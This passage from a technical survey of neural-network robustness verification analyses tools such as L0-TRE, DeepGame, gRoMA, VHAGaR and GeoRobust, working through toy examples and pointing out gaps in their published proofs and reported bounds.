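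To compute the upper bound, the tool applies the worst change of the most sensitive set, adds that of the next set, and continues down the ranking until the class flips. The result is an adversarial example, but some of its changes may be unnecessary. The tool therefore restores pixels to their original values one by one, and leaves a pixel restored if the class stays flipped. If u pixels remain changed, the maximum safe radius is at most u − 1.

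A graphics processor classifies a large batch of images much faster than one image at a time. L0-TRE puts the altered images for all test images, pixel sets and grid values into one array and sends it to the network as a batch. It then reshapes the confidences into a table with axes for grid values, test images and pixel sets. Taking the minimum along the grid-value axis gives all the sensitivities. L0-TRE gets all the upper bounds from a second batch, which contains the partly combined changes for all images.

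Ruan and colleagues count a whole batch of images as one network query, so they report one query for the sensitivities and one more for the upper bounds. For one image of 14 by 14 pixels and a step of 0.25, the first batch contains 784 altered images at t = 1, about 306,000 at t = 2 and 79 million at t = 3. An online service that charges for each image would charge for all of them. Parallel processing reduces the time per altered image but not the number of images. In an experiment on attacks, it made the tool 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

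### A four-pixel image

A toy image has four black pixels, x₁ to x₄, each with the value 0. There are only two classes, so the confidence in the original class falls whenever the margin does. The margin is

w = 1 − 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.2x₃ − 0.1x₄ − 0.55x₄(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The last term means that x₄ has little effect alone but a large effect combined with other pixels. With a step of 0.25, each pixel takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

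In the first round, the tool tries 16 altered images. White, the value 1, lowers the margin most for every pixel, by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The lowest margin is 0.6, so no single-pixel change on the grid alters the decision, and the lower bound is 1.

For the upper bound, the tool whitens the pixels in order of sensitivity. The margin falls to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally −1.65, when all four pixels are white. The tool then tries to restore them. Restoring x₁ gives a margin of −0.7, so the class stays flipped and x₁ is left black. Restoring any of the other three as well would bring the original class back. Changing those three pixels is therefore enough to flip the class, so the maximum safe radius is at most 2.

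The second round covers six pairs of pixels and 96 altered images. Whitening both x₁ and x₄ gives a margin of −0.05, so two pixels are enough to change the decision and the radius is exactly 1.

| Round | Altered images | Lowest margin | Smallest adversarial example | Maximum safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 16 | 0.6 | 3 pixels | 1 to 2, estimate 1.5 ± 0.5 |
| t = 2 | 96 | −0.05 | 2 pixels | 1 |

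Restoring pixels removes unnecessary changes but does not always produce the smallest adversarial example. If the tool had tried to restore the pixels in the opposite order, starting with x₄, only x₁ and x₄ would have stayed changed, and the bounds would have met after the first round.

Ruan and colleagues try to prove that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next. Their proof assumes that a larger loss of confidence never requires more changed pixels, which isn't true in general. The tool can still prevent the upper bound from rising by keeping the smallest adversarial example found so far. If the tool recognises the smallest adversarial example on the grid, the bounds then meet no later than the round where t equals that example's size, because that round covers every set of that many pixels.

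Reaching that round may take a long time, because running all the rounds on an image with n pixels means testing about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ altered images. Ruan and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, but in their proof they only count the steps of this exhaustive search, which doesn't rule out a faster method.

### When the lower bound can be wrong

The central theorem about L0-TRE says that if the tool returns a lower bound of l, no change to l or fewer pixels can alter the decision. The tool has tested only grid values, so the theorem needs a limit on what the margin does between them. If the grid leaves no pixel value more than ε/2 from a tested one, an image with t changed pixels is at most √t · ε/2 in L2 from an image on the grid. With a Lipschitz constant K for the margin, the decision is safe if

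lowest margin on the grid > K · √t · ε/2.

Here L2 measures how far pixel values lie from the grid, and L0 only counts the pixels in a set. L0 cannot also measure distance from the grid, because it counts even the smallest change to a pixel as one.

In the toy classifier, the margin never falls by more than 1.75 per unit of change in one pixel. Every value of a pixel is within 0.125 of a tested value or the original one, so the true minimum margin when one pixel changes is at most 0.22 below the 0.6 that the tool found. The margin therefore stays positive, and the lower bound of 1 is valid.

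A real network needs much larger margins. Syed and Hu bound the Lipschitz constant of a small digit classifier's scores at 17.32, which gives a constant of 24.5 for the margin. With a grid step of 0.25, the margin at every grid point would have to exceed 3.1 at t = 1 and 5.3 at t = 3. Ruan and colleagues state a grid-error bound of this kind, but L0-TRE checks only whether the class has changed, and the proof of the lower bound in their Appendix A.2 omits the grid error. Without a valid K, the lower bound holds only for the grid points.

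The proof has another gap, which a finer grid would not close. L0-TRE checks the class only for the set with the largest loss of confidence. With three classes, a smaller loss can flip the decision:

| Image | Class A | Class B | Class C | Loss for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| x₁ changed | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| x₂ changed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

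Changing x₁ lowers the confidence in class A the most, but A remains the top class because B and C split the lost confidence. Changing x₂ lowers A's confidence less but raises B's above it. L0-TRE would check only x₁, find that the class stays the same, and raise the lower bound to 1, although changing x₂ alone changes the decision.

The proof in Appendix A.2 is by contradiction. Suppose an adversarial example changes at most l pixels. Those pixels belong to some set of l pixels, and changing this set lowers confidence in the original class by no more than changing the most sensitive set does. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the altered image for the most sensitive set must have changed class too. This is correct with two classes, because the class changes exactly when confidence in the original class drops below 50%, and a larger drop cannot reverse that. The conclusion doesn't follow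 when there are three or more classes, so the proof does not cover the ten-class networks in the experiments.

The same problem can arise within one set of pixels. The tool keeps only the grid values that give the lowest confidence in the original class, even though other values for the same pixels may have flipped the decision.

The tool could fix this problem without any more queries by checking the class of every altered image, since the first batch already returns the network's confidences for each one. It could also keep the existing check and accept its result only when the lowest confidence in the original class is above 50%. If the program follows the description in the papers, some of the reported lower bounds may be too high. The upper bounds are not affected.

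### Results on 7,700 digits

Ruan and colleagues tested L0-TRE on two MNIST networks, using a laptop with a GPU. One network reads digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and classifies 98.73% of the test images correctly. They ran L0-TRE on this network for 5,300 images, with up to three rounds and a step of 0.25. At t = 1, each image took less than 0.1 seconds, and for most images the lower and upper bounds met after a few rounds.

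One of the worst cases was an image with lower and upper bounds of 1 and 27 at t = 1, and 2 and 3 at t = 2. Both versions of the paper report that the "uncertainty radius" fell from 26 to 1, but these figures are the full gaps between the bounds. They define the radius as half the gap, so it fell from 13 to 0.5.

The numbers 27 and 3 are the sizes of adversarial examples, in pixels. If some set of three pixels can change the decision but no set of two can, then at most two pixels can safely change. Under that definition the maximum safe radius is exactly 2, and the search could have stopped at t = 2. Wu reports that the bounds met at 3 in the third round, because the thesis defines the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which in L0 is one pixel more.

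For the whole set of 5,300 images, the estimate was 1.97 at t = 1. The 2019 paper gives a final value of 2.1 and puts the error of the first estimate at under 7%, but Wu describes 2.1 as the estimate at t = 2, when some images were still undecided. These figures also follow the papers' formal definition, which averages the number of pixels needed to change the decision, so an average of 2.1 corresponds to an average safe radius of about 1.1 pixels.

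The agreement between 1.97 and 2.1 became visible only after the second round. Under the rules in Wu's thesis, every image has a lower bound of exactly 1 after the first round. The midpoint was 1.97, so the average upper bound must have been 2.94, and the tool could guarantee only 1.97 ± 0.97 at that point. The estimate was much more accurate than this guarantee implied, at least on this network.

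The other network takes full-size digits as input, has tens of thousands of hidden neurons and classifies 99.16% of test images correctly. Ruan and colleagues tested it on 2,400 images and stopped at t = 2, which requires 4.9 million altered images per digit. They report tight bounds for most images. Wu finds higher average robustness for this network than for the one with reduced images and suggests that training on full-size digits may be why. But one pixel of a reduced digit covers the area of four pixels in a full-size one, so the two averages do not measure the same amount of change to an image.

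### What the midpoint hides

When the bounds are far apart, the midpoint mostly reflects the upper bound, which depends on how good the tool is at finding adversarial examples. Ruan and colleagues stopped at t = 1 in a test on five ImageNet classifiers with one photograph. They rank VGG-16 as the most robust, with an estimate of 15, and AlexNet as the least robust, with 2. AlexNet's result is informative because the tool changed the decision by altering two pixels and found no single pixel that would do so. The lower bound for VGG-16 can't have been much above 1 after one round, so an estimate of 15 means that the smallest adversarial example found had nearly 30 changed pixels, and a better search might have found one with two.

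Comparisons between network designs have the same weakness. Ruan and colleagues trained seven MNIST networks and ran two rounds on 1,000 images for each. They conclude that too many convolutional layers make a network less robust and that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, may make it more robust. In the thesis, Wu draws the opposite conclusions from seven networks with the same names and accuracies, finding that adding convolutional layers is likely to help and batch normalisation may do harm. The only shared conclusion is that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean greater robustness.

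When used as an attack, L0-TRE does not need the lower bound. Ruan and colleagues compared its upper-bound method with five other tools on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.62 pixels on average after a single round, the fewest of all the tools. On MNIST, it was about as good as the best competitors and between 18 and 1,050 times as fast as the others. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 78.3% of test images correctly, so it may have been easy to attack.

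### DeepGame

L0-TRE relies on the L0 norm counting each changed pixel as one, however much it changes. The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms depend on the size of the change, so they need a different search. DeepGame, which Wu and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper on game-based verification (journal version 2020), treats this search as a two-player game.

The tool first divides the pixels into non-overlapping features. It can use SIFT, a standard algorithm that detects distinctive local patterns without using the classifier, or a map of pixel sensitivities like the one from L0-TRE. In each turn, Player I chooses a feature, and Player II raises or lowers one pixel in it by a fixed amount τ. The game ends when the image becomes an adversarial example or moves beyond a chosen distance from the original. The score is the final image's distance from the original.

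If both players try to minimize the score, the best play leads to the nearest adversarial example reachable in steps of size τ, and the distance to that example is the grid radius. If Player I tries to maximize the score instead, the game measures how well the network resists changes when a defender chooses the features. Wu illustrates the difference with a photograph of a cat. Changing two pixels in different features is enough to alter the decision, but an attacker restricted to a single feature needs three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. An attacker allowed to change four pixels can therefore succeed unless the changes must stay in the grass.

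The number of possible games is enormous, so DeepGame computes lower and upper bounds on the score. For the upper bound, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose moves and keeps the nearest adversarial example it finds.

For the lower bound in the cooperative game, DeepGame uses A*, a search method that keeps a list of unfinished games. For each game, it adds the distance covered so far to a minimum for the distance still to go, and it continues the game with the lowest total. That lowest total is a lower bound on the grid radius as long as the minimum is never too high. A* with such a minimum is called admissible. (For the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result.)

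A Lipschitz constant can supply this minimum, since an image with margin w must move at least w/K before its class can change. In the four-pixel example with L1 distance, K is 1.75, so the original image gives a first lower bound of 1/1.75 = 0.57. Suppose τ is 0.5. Raising x₁ by one step leaves a margin of 0.8, for a total of 0.5 + 0.8/1.75 = 0.96. The other three first moves have higher totals, so the lower bound rises to 0.96. All continuations of the move on x₁ have totals above 1.3, so A* next expands the move on x₂, whose total of 0.99 becomes the new lower bound. The search ends at a distance of 2, for example with x₁ and x₄ both white.

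But 2 is a lower bound only for images on the grid. The image (1, 0.14, 0, 0.77) also changes the decision and is only 1.91 away from the original. To cover such images, the tool must bound how far the true radius can lie below the grid radius.

### The Lipschitz condition behind the grid

Wu surrounds each grid image with a cell that contains all images within half a grid width, so the cells cover the whole ball. For n pixels, half a grid width is nτ/2 in L1, √n · τ/2 in L2 and τ/2 in L-infinity. If no grid image with the original class has an adversarial example in its cell, the true radius is at most half a grid width below the grid radius.

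For a 28-by-28 image and τ = 0.1, this error is 0.05 in L-infinity but 1.4 in L2, more than the distance of 0.88 that was enough to fool the traffic-sign network in the first section. Reducing the L2 error to 0.1 would require steps of about 0.007, or about 140 values per pixel.

To rule out adversarial examples inside the cells, Wu requires a sufficiently large margin at every grid image in the ball. If K bounds the change in the margin between any two classes, the condition is

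margin ≥ K · (half a grid width).

In L2 with more than four pixels, this condition fails whenever the grid contains an adversarial example, which is exactly when there is a grid radius to correct. Neighbouring grid images are a distance τ apart, which is then less than half a grid width, so each grid image's neighbours lie inside its own cell and must have the same class. Repeating this from neighbour to neighbour gives every grid image in the ball the original class. The same happens in L1 with more than two pixels. In L-infinity the cells only touch, so the condition can hold when the grid contains an adversarial example, but only if the decision boundary runs exactly along the cell faces.

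The theorem is still useful for proving safety. If the margin condition holds at every grid image in some ball around the original, the ball contains no adversarial example, so its radius is a valid lower bound. The verifier can repeat this with larger balls until the condition fails. It can't get a guaranteed lower bound by subtracting half a grid width from the distance between the original and an adversarial example on the grid.

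Wu's method assumes only that a Lipschitz constant K exists, and it uses a fixed τ instead of a value for K. The lower bound from A* applies only to the grid unless someone checks the margin condition with a valid K.

### From images to video

Wu's thesis presents L0-TRE and DeepGame as parts of one framework and adds a third tool, DeepVideo. All three approach the distance to the nearest adversarial example from above and below:

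| Tool | What changes | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0-TRE | Number of pixels | Combined changes, then removal of unnecessary ones | Every set of t pixels |
| DeepGame | Pixel values within features | Monte Carlo tree search | A*, or alpha-beta pruning in the competitive game |
| DeepVideo | Motion between frames | Gradient-based search | A* |

DeepVideo changes the optical flow, a field of arrows showing how each point moves between frames. Player I chooses one of the flows in the clip and Player II changes values within it. The classifier combines a convolutional network for the individual frames with an LSTM for their sequence. Wu tested it on UCF101, which contains 13,320 clips of 101 kinds of human action, such as throwing a hammer.

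DeepVideo uses gradients to compute its upper bounds, so it needs more than query access. Its safe radius also depends on the method used to compute optical flow. Assuming that a point keeps its brightness as it moves gives only one equation for the two components of its motion, so every flow method adds further assumptions. Two methods can therefore compute different flows for the same clip, which lead to different radii.

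## Does a result on a test set say anything about all inputs?

Dataset robustness describes the images in one test set, but users of a network usually care about inputs they haven't seen yet. They may want an expectation over the distribution that produced the test images, such as the average safe radius of all digits from the same source. A test set can support a claim of this kind, to a degree that a formula makes precise. Users may instead want a property of every input in the domain, which for an image classifier includes pure noise, and a test set can't establish that however large it is.

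### From a test set to its distribution

Ruan and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the test average can be from the expected value. If N independent values all lie between a and b, the probability that their average is off by e or more is at most

2 · exp(−2Ne² / (b − a)²).

At 95% confidence, the error is therefore at most (b − a) · √(1.84/N).

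In the previous section, L0-TRE needed to change an average of 2.1 pixels to fool a network on 5,300 reduced digits. Each digit has 196 pixels, so the number of changes needed for one digit could be anything from 1 to 196, and the formula gives an error of 3.6, which makes the result nearly useless. The error is so large because the formula has to allow for rare digits that need very many changes. Counting every value above 10 as 10 reduces the error to 0.17. Capping can only lower the average, so the capped average minus 0.17 is still a valid lower bound on the expected number of changes without the cap.

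Suppose that a verifier had proved all 5,300 digits robust at some radius. If a share p of the distribution were not robust, a sample of this size would contain no such digits with probability (1 − p)⁵³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.057%. At 95% confidence, at most about one digit in 1,770 is not robust. A service that reads a million digits a day could still receive more than 500 of these daily. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that the distribution never produces, and the network could fail on all of them without changing the result on the sample.

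### gRoMA

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates an expectation of this kind for each class, using queries alone. The tool draws random images of a class. For each image the network classifies correctly, an older tool, RoMA, tries random changes and estimates how likely such a change is to give a wrong class too much confidence. gRoMA then averages the results. Because the score is an average over both images and random changes, even a score close to 100% does not rule out adversarial examples.

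Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images per class, which took less than 21 minutes for each class. Robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Levy and colleagues call airplanes significantly more robust, but their allowed error of 5 percentage points is more than ten times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. They also chose airplane images that mostly show one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320-200.

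Even the 5-point error depends on an assumption. For 100 scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper bound of 2 · exp(−0.5) = 1.21 on the probability of a larger error, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Levy and colleagues report a probability below 0.16% for ships because they assume that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, as they almost always would in a normal distribution. But no score can exceed 100%, and the averages are just below that, so large deviations must be downwards. A rare image with a very low score would fall outside the assumed range, and a sample of 100 images may not include one.

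*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA and gRoMA as tools for regulation. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and the tools would check whether a system meets the limit. The resulting certificate would not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl base the scheme on aviation, where flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. By the calculation above, showing a failure rate of one in a billion per input at 95% confidence would take about three billion samples without a failure. RoMA uses far fewer because it fits a normal distribution to the confidences and extrapolates. They acknowledge that the confidences do not always follow a normal distribution.

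### Why the simplest all-input property fails

No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input, because only a classifier that gives every input the same class can guarantee that any two inputs within a distance d of each other get the same class. If a classifier gives one input class A and another class B, we can go from the first to the second in steps no longer than d. The class must change at some step, and the two ends of that step violate the requirement. In the toy classifier from the first section, which scores class A as 3x₁ and class B as 4x₂, the inputs (0.401, 0.3) and (0.399, 0.3) get different classes although they are only 0.002 apart.

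One fix is to require robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, 2024) measure confidence by the margin and look for the lowest threshold above which no allowed change alters the class. If each pixel of the toy classifier may change by up to 0.1, the margin for A can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so every input with a margin above 0.7 is safe. A lower threshold would not work because it would include (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is exactly 0.7 and moving to (0.4, 0.3) brings it to zero. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, 2024) apply the threshold to the softmax confidence instead.

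Another fix is to limit how much each output may change, without referring to classes. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, look for a small v such that no output changes by more than v between any two inputs within d of each other. If a classifier's highest output for an input exceeds every other output by more than 2v, then all inputs within d of it get the same class. Such a limit is also a natural requirement for networks that output a quantity rather than a class.

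The classifier can also abstain. Suppose K is a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin, and the classifier refuses to answer whenever the margin is Kd or less. If an input gets a class, then no input within distance d of it gets a different class, although some may get no answer. Athavale and colleagues describe such a design by Leino and colleagues (2021). The design is more useful when K is tight. With the constant of 24.5 from the previous section, for a small digit classifier, the classifier would have to refuse every input with a margin of 2.45 or less to cover an L2 radius of 0.1.

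A wrong K makes the guarantee false for every input. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier programs of this type are unsound in ways an attacker can exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common way to compute a matrix's spectral norm. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which developers can prove that code meets its specification, and proved the certifier correct.

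### Two copies of one network

Each of these properties compares the network's outputs on two inputs, while ordinary verifiers analyse one run. White-box tools therefore combine two copies of the network into one, so that the property concerns a single run of the combined network. One copy receives x and the other x′, and a constraint keeps x and x′ within d of each other. This doubles the number of ReLUs, so K unstable ReLUs in the original network can produce 4ᴷ sign combinations instead of 2ᴷ.

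The tool also needs to keep the two copies linked. The two-unit network from the section on white-box tools computes z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, and its output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 2. Suppose that each input may change by up to 0.1. Interval propagation bounds y between −1 and 5 in both copies, so a tool that looks at each copy separately can only show that the outputs differ by at most 6, while the true maximum is 0.3.

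The interleaving encoding of Wang and colleagues adds a variable for the difference between the two copies at every neuron. In the example, z₁ and z₂ each differ by at most 0.3. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ also differ by at most 0.3 each, and y by at most 0.6. Wang and colleagues improve on this by bounding each ReLU's output difference between two straight lines that depend on its input difference:

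(Δz − 0.3)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δz + 0.3)/2.

Substituting these gives Δy ≤ (Δx₁ − Δx₂)/2 + 0.3, which is at most 0.4. To keep the computation manageable, the method also divides the network into blocks of a few layers and uses the exact ReLU only where the straight lines are least accurate.

For a network with 32 hidden neurons that predicts fuel consumption, their bound was 40% above the exact value and took 5 seconds to compute. With 64 hidden neurons it took 50 seconds, while neither of two exact methods finished within 24 hours. For the largest digit classifier, which has 5,824 hidden neurons according to the table of results (the text gives 7,176), it took 3.5 hours. They proved that pixel changes of up to 2/255 never change one of this classifier's outputs by more than 1.521. Attacks on the dataset images produced a change of 0.519, so the maximum lies between these two figures.

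Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that follows another car and estimates the distance to it from camera images. The controller keeps the car safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They proved that pixel changes of up to 2/255 alter the estimate by at most 0.0568, added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, and concluded that the system is safe because the total, 0.1298, is below 0.14. But 0.0730 is the largest error in their dataset, not a bound for all images. The proof would fail if an unseen image had an ordinary error above 0.083.

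### Softmax confidence

Athavale and colleagues pass their doubled network to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex. Marabou cannot handle softmax, so they approximate it with straight line segments. The resulting error in the confidence grows with the number of classes. It is negligible for two classes and 0.17 for three, and their formula gives 0.5 for ten. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data, such as loan applications, and most proofs took less than a minute.

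Some of these proofs may guarantee very little. For two of the two-class networks, the property held at every confidence above 0.5. The top class of two always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so except for exact ties, this is the same as the simplest property, which holds only if the answer never depends on the continuous inputs. For the network that rates loan applicants, Athavale and colleagues report robustness at all input distances above a confidence of 0.75. If that is correct and one input had a confidence above 0.75, the network would have to put every other input in the same class. Since the network uses both classes, no input can then have a confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee applies to none. They warn in general terms that a network with low confidence can count as safe only because no input reaches the threshold.

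Two papers from 2026 continue this work on all-input properties. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* represents the differences between the two runs with zonotopes and reports better results for softmax confidence than earlier methods. It puts the limit of earlier verifiers at tens of neurons, which is accurate for Athavale and colleagues' tool but not for Wang and colleagues' method. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies branch and bound to properties that compare several runs, with all-input robustness as its main example.

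### VHAGaR's anytime bounds

VHAGaR (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen) computes the lowest safe threshold for the margin. It encodes both copies as a mixed-integer program, but such solvers can't handle a condition on infinitely many inputs, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which an input can still change class. Any such input gives an anytime lower bound on the threshold, and the solver's relaxation gives an anytime upper bound.

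Two additions speed this up. If the allowed change is a black square in one corner, neurons that don't depend on the corner have equal values in both copies, so both copies can share one on/off switch for each of these neurons. VHAGaR also runs an attack before the solver starts, to look for inputs with a high margin that still flip. The attack starts from 10,000 images and adjusts both the images and the changes, whereas an ordinary attack only changes a given image. On a digit classifier with 540 neurons, the bounds met after 72 seconds. Without the additions, they were still far apart after ten minutes.

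Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and allowed three hours for each pair of an original and a target class. With ten classes, that makes 90 pairs. The table gives averages over the pairs, with every margin as a percentage of the highest margin the network can give to any input of the original class:

| Network | Allowed change | Bounds on the safe threshold | Time | Highest margin in the dataset |
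|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 9 to 9 | 0.8 min | 30 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23 to 44 | 180 min | 30 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80 to 81 | 1.6 min | 30 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 5 × 5 black square near the centre | 18 to 19 | 2.4 min | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 30 to 59 | 178 min | 46 |

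Across all tests, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds was 1.9 percentage points, but it was much wider when every pixel could change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report a gap of 154.7 for Marabou, which they adapted to the task with a binary search. That comparison overstates VHAGaR's advantage, because Marabou's upper bounds in the main results are all above 100, and capping them at 100 would have narrowed its gap.

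The last column matters more for users. On the smaller MNIST network, only inputs with margins above about 81% are guaranteed to keep their classification under a 10° rotation. No image in the dataset has a margin above 30%, so the guarantee is correct but covers none of them. For the corner square, the guarantee covers every image with a margin above 9%.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also measured how much a search over a dataset can miss. They searched 70,000 images for the highest margin at which an allowed change still alters the class. On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as the values from this search. For the corner square, VHAGaR's bound was 9% but the search gave 0%, because the corners of MNIST digits are already black and blackening them changes nothing. VHAGaR's counterexample must have a bright corner, so a digit reader would rarely if ever receive such an image.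 Restricting the property to meaningful images would exclude such cases, but that requires a formal description of those images, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note generally does not exist.

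## Can a verifier handle large networks by searching only a few transformations?

The query-based verifiers described so far slow down sharply with every extra pixel that may change. Tilting a camera or moving it closer changes every pixel at once, but a few numbers describe the whole change. Rotation takes one parameter, scaling one and shifting the image two, regardless of the number of pixels in the image or neurons in the network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, used this idea to build GeoRobust, a black-box verifier that searches the allowed parameter values for the transformation that gives the lowest margin.

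The usual perturbation sets fit such changes badly. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white. An L-infinity ball that contains the rotated image must then have a radius of 1, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

### From angles to pixel values

To rotate an image, a program works out where each pixel of the new image lay in the old one. That position usually falls between pixels. Bilinear resampling averages the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. Between a black pixel (0) and a white one (1), the result rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the program copied the nearest pixel instead, the value would jump from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, and there would be no Lipschitz constant.

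The bilinear average changes by at most 1 for each pixel of horizontal or vertical movement. A point at distance ρ from the centre of the image moves ρ pixels per radian of rotation, so its value changes by at most √2 · ρ per radian. In the corner of a 28-by-28 image, ρ is 19.1 and the limit is 27 per radian, or 0.47 per degree. Wang and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind exists for every parameter. Since Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed, the margin has a Lipschitz constant with respect to the angle whenever the network has one with respect to the pixels.

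For a small network, this is enough to prove robustness. Together, the limits for all 784 pixels mean that the image moves by at most 7.9 in L2 per degree of rotation. The margin of the small digit classifier from the section on dataset robustness has a Lipschitz constant of 24.5, so it changes by at most about 194 per degree. If the margin is 5 at every angle, an evenly spaced grid of about 1,200 queries proves robustness for all rotations between −30° and 30°. With a constant of 36 million, the product of the layer constants for AlexNet, the same proof would need more than a billion queries. GeoRobust therefore uses a search method that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

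(The matrix that Wang and colleagues print for combined changes applies the scaling factor only to the cosines. A nominal rotation of 20° with a factor of 0.9 is then really one of 22° with a factor of 0.91, so the range tested differs slightly from the range stated.)

### DIRECT

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published the search method, DIRECT, in 1993. It resembles the box-splitting method from the section on the saw-tooth bound. That method subtracts K times a box's size from the value at its centre, then splits the box with the lowest result. DIRECT has no K, so it splits every box that could come out lowest for some K.

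The method first rescales the parameter ranges to a unit cube whose centre is the unchanged image. Suppose the only parameter is an angle between −30° and 30°. DIRECT queries 0°, then −20° and 20°, and cuts the range into three boxes, each 20° wide, with a query at the centre of each. Later cuts into thirds keep every query at the centre of a box, because the old centre becomes the centre of the middle third, whereas cutting a box in half would leave the old query on an edge.

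With several parameters, DIRECT makes two queries along each of the box's longest sides. It cuts first along the side where it found the lowest margin, so that the most promising points end up in the largest new boxes. With four parameters, DIRECT makes eight new queries in the first round and ends it with nine boxes.

To decide what to split next, let m be the margin at a box's centre and s the box's half-width. DIRECT splits box p if some K > 0 satisfies both

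m_p − K·s_p ≤ m_q − K·s_q for every other box q, and

m_p − K·s_p ≤ m_min − τ|m_min|,

where m_min is the lowest margin found so far. The small number τ, usually between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, stops the search from spending queries on negligible improvements. Three boxes with round numbers show how the rule works:

| Box | Margin at centre | Half-width | Possible minimum if K = 0.5 | Possible minimum if K = 3 |
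|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.295 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Box 1 has the lowest possible minimum for every K below 1.05, and box 2 has it for every K above 1.05, so DIRECT splits both. Splitting box 1 refines the best result so far, while splitting box 2 explores a region about which little is known. Box 3 never has the lowest possible minimum, because box 2 is the same size and has a lower margin.

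Jones and colleagues designed the rule to save queries, but a graphics processor classifies a batch of images in little more time than a single image. GeoRobust therefore splits up to α boxes of each size instead of one. It ranks boxes of equal size by the width of the range of K over which each would be chosen ahead of boxes of other sizes. With α = 2, it would also split box 3, which DIRECT would probably reach a few rounds later. GeoRobust sends all the queries of a round to the network together. In a test on ResNet50, an image classifier with 26 million parameters, raising α from 1 to 3 and allowing two more levels of splitting increased the time per image from 6.9 to 16.1 seconds.

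### Convergence and the reported lower bound

Wang and colleagues describe GeoRobust as an anytime method with provable guarantees. One guarantee concerns what happens if the search runs long enough. In every round, the search splits at least one box of the largest size, because a sufficiently large K always favours size. Every box therefore gets split eventually, the queries fill the cube, and the lowest margin found approaches the true minimum. This argument needs only a continuous function. (GeoRobust also limits how often it may cut each side, so in practice it converges only to within a tolerance.)

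For a Lipschitz function on the unit cube, Wang and colleagues bound the remaining gap after T rounds with n parameters by

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n).

With K = 3 and 150 rounds, the limit used in most of the ImageNet tests, the gap is at most 0.02 for one parameter and 0.86 for four. The second figure is larger than any margin in the table above. Reducing the four-parameter gap to 0.05 would take about 13 million rounds. A user who does not know K cannot calculate the gap.

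The lower bound that GeoRobust reports when it stops can be wrong. GeoRobust calculates it by taking the lowest margin found and subtracting the steepest observed slope times the half-width of the box with that margin. (With several parameters, it uses the sum of the half-widths.) The observed slope may be too small, as explained in the section on Lipschitz constants. Even if the slope is right, the bound can still be wrong because it ignores all the other boxes.

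Suppose that K = 3 is valid for the boxes in the table. GeoRobust would use only box 1 and report a lower bound of 0.27 and the network as robust. The margin in box 2 could be as low as −0.1, so the queries do not rule out a counterexample there. Wang and colleagues state that the bound holds if the best box contains the global minimum, but the algorithm does not check this condition.

The bound also looks more precise than it is. For rotations between −20° and 20°, a box that GeoRobust has cut six times is only 0.055° wide. The reported lower bound then lies just below the lowest margin found, even if the search has hardly explored the other angles. The search can also find a steeper slope at any time, so the lower bound may fall as the run continues, which a true anytime bound never does. The upper bound, which is the lowest margin found, has neither problem.

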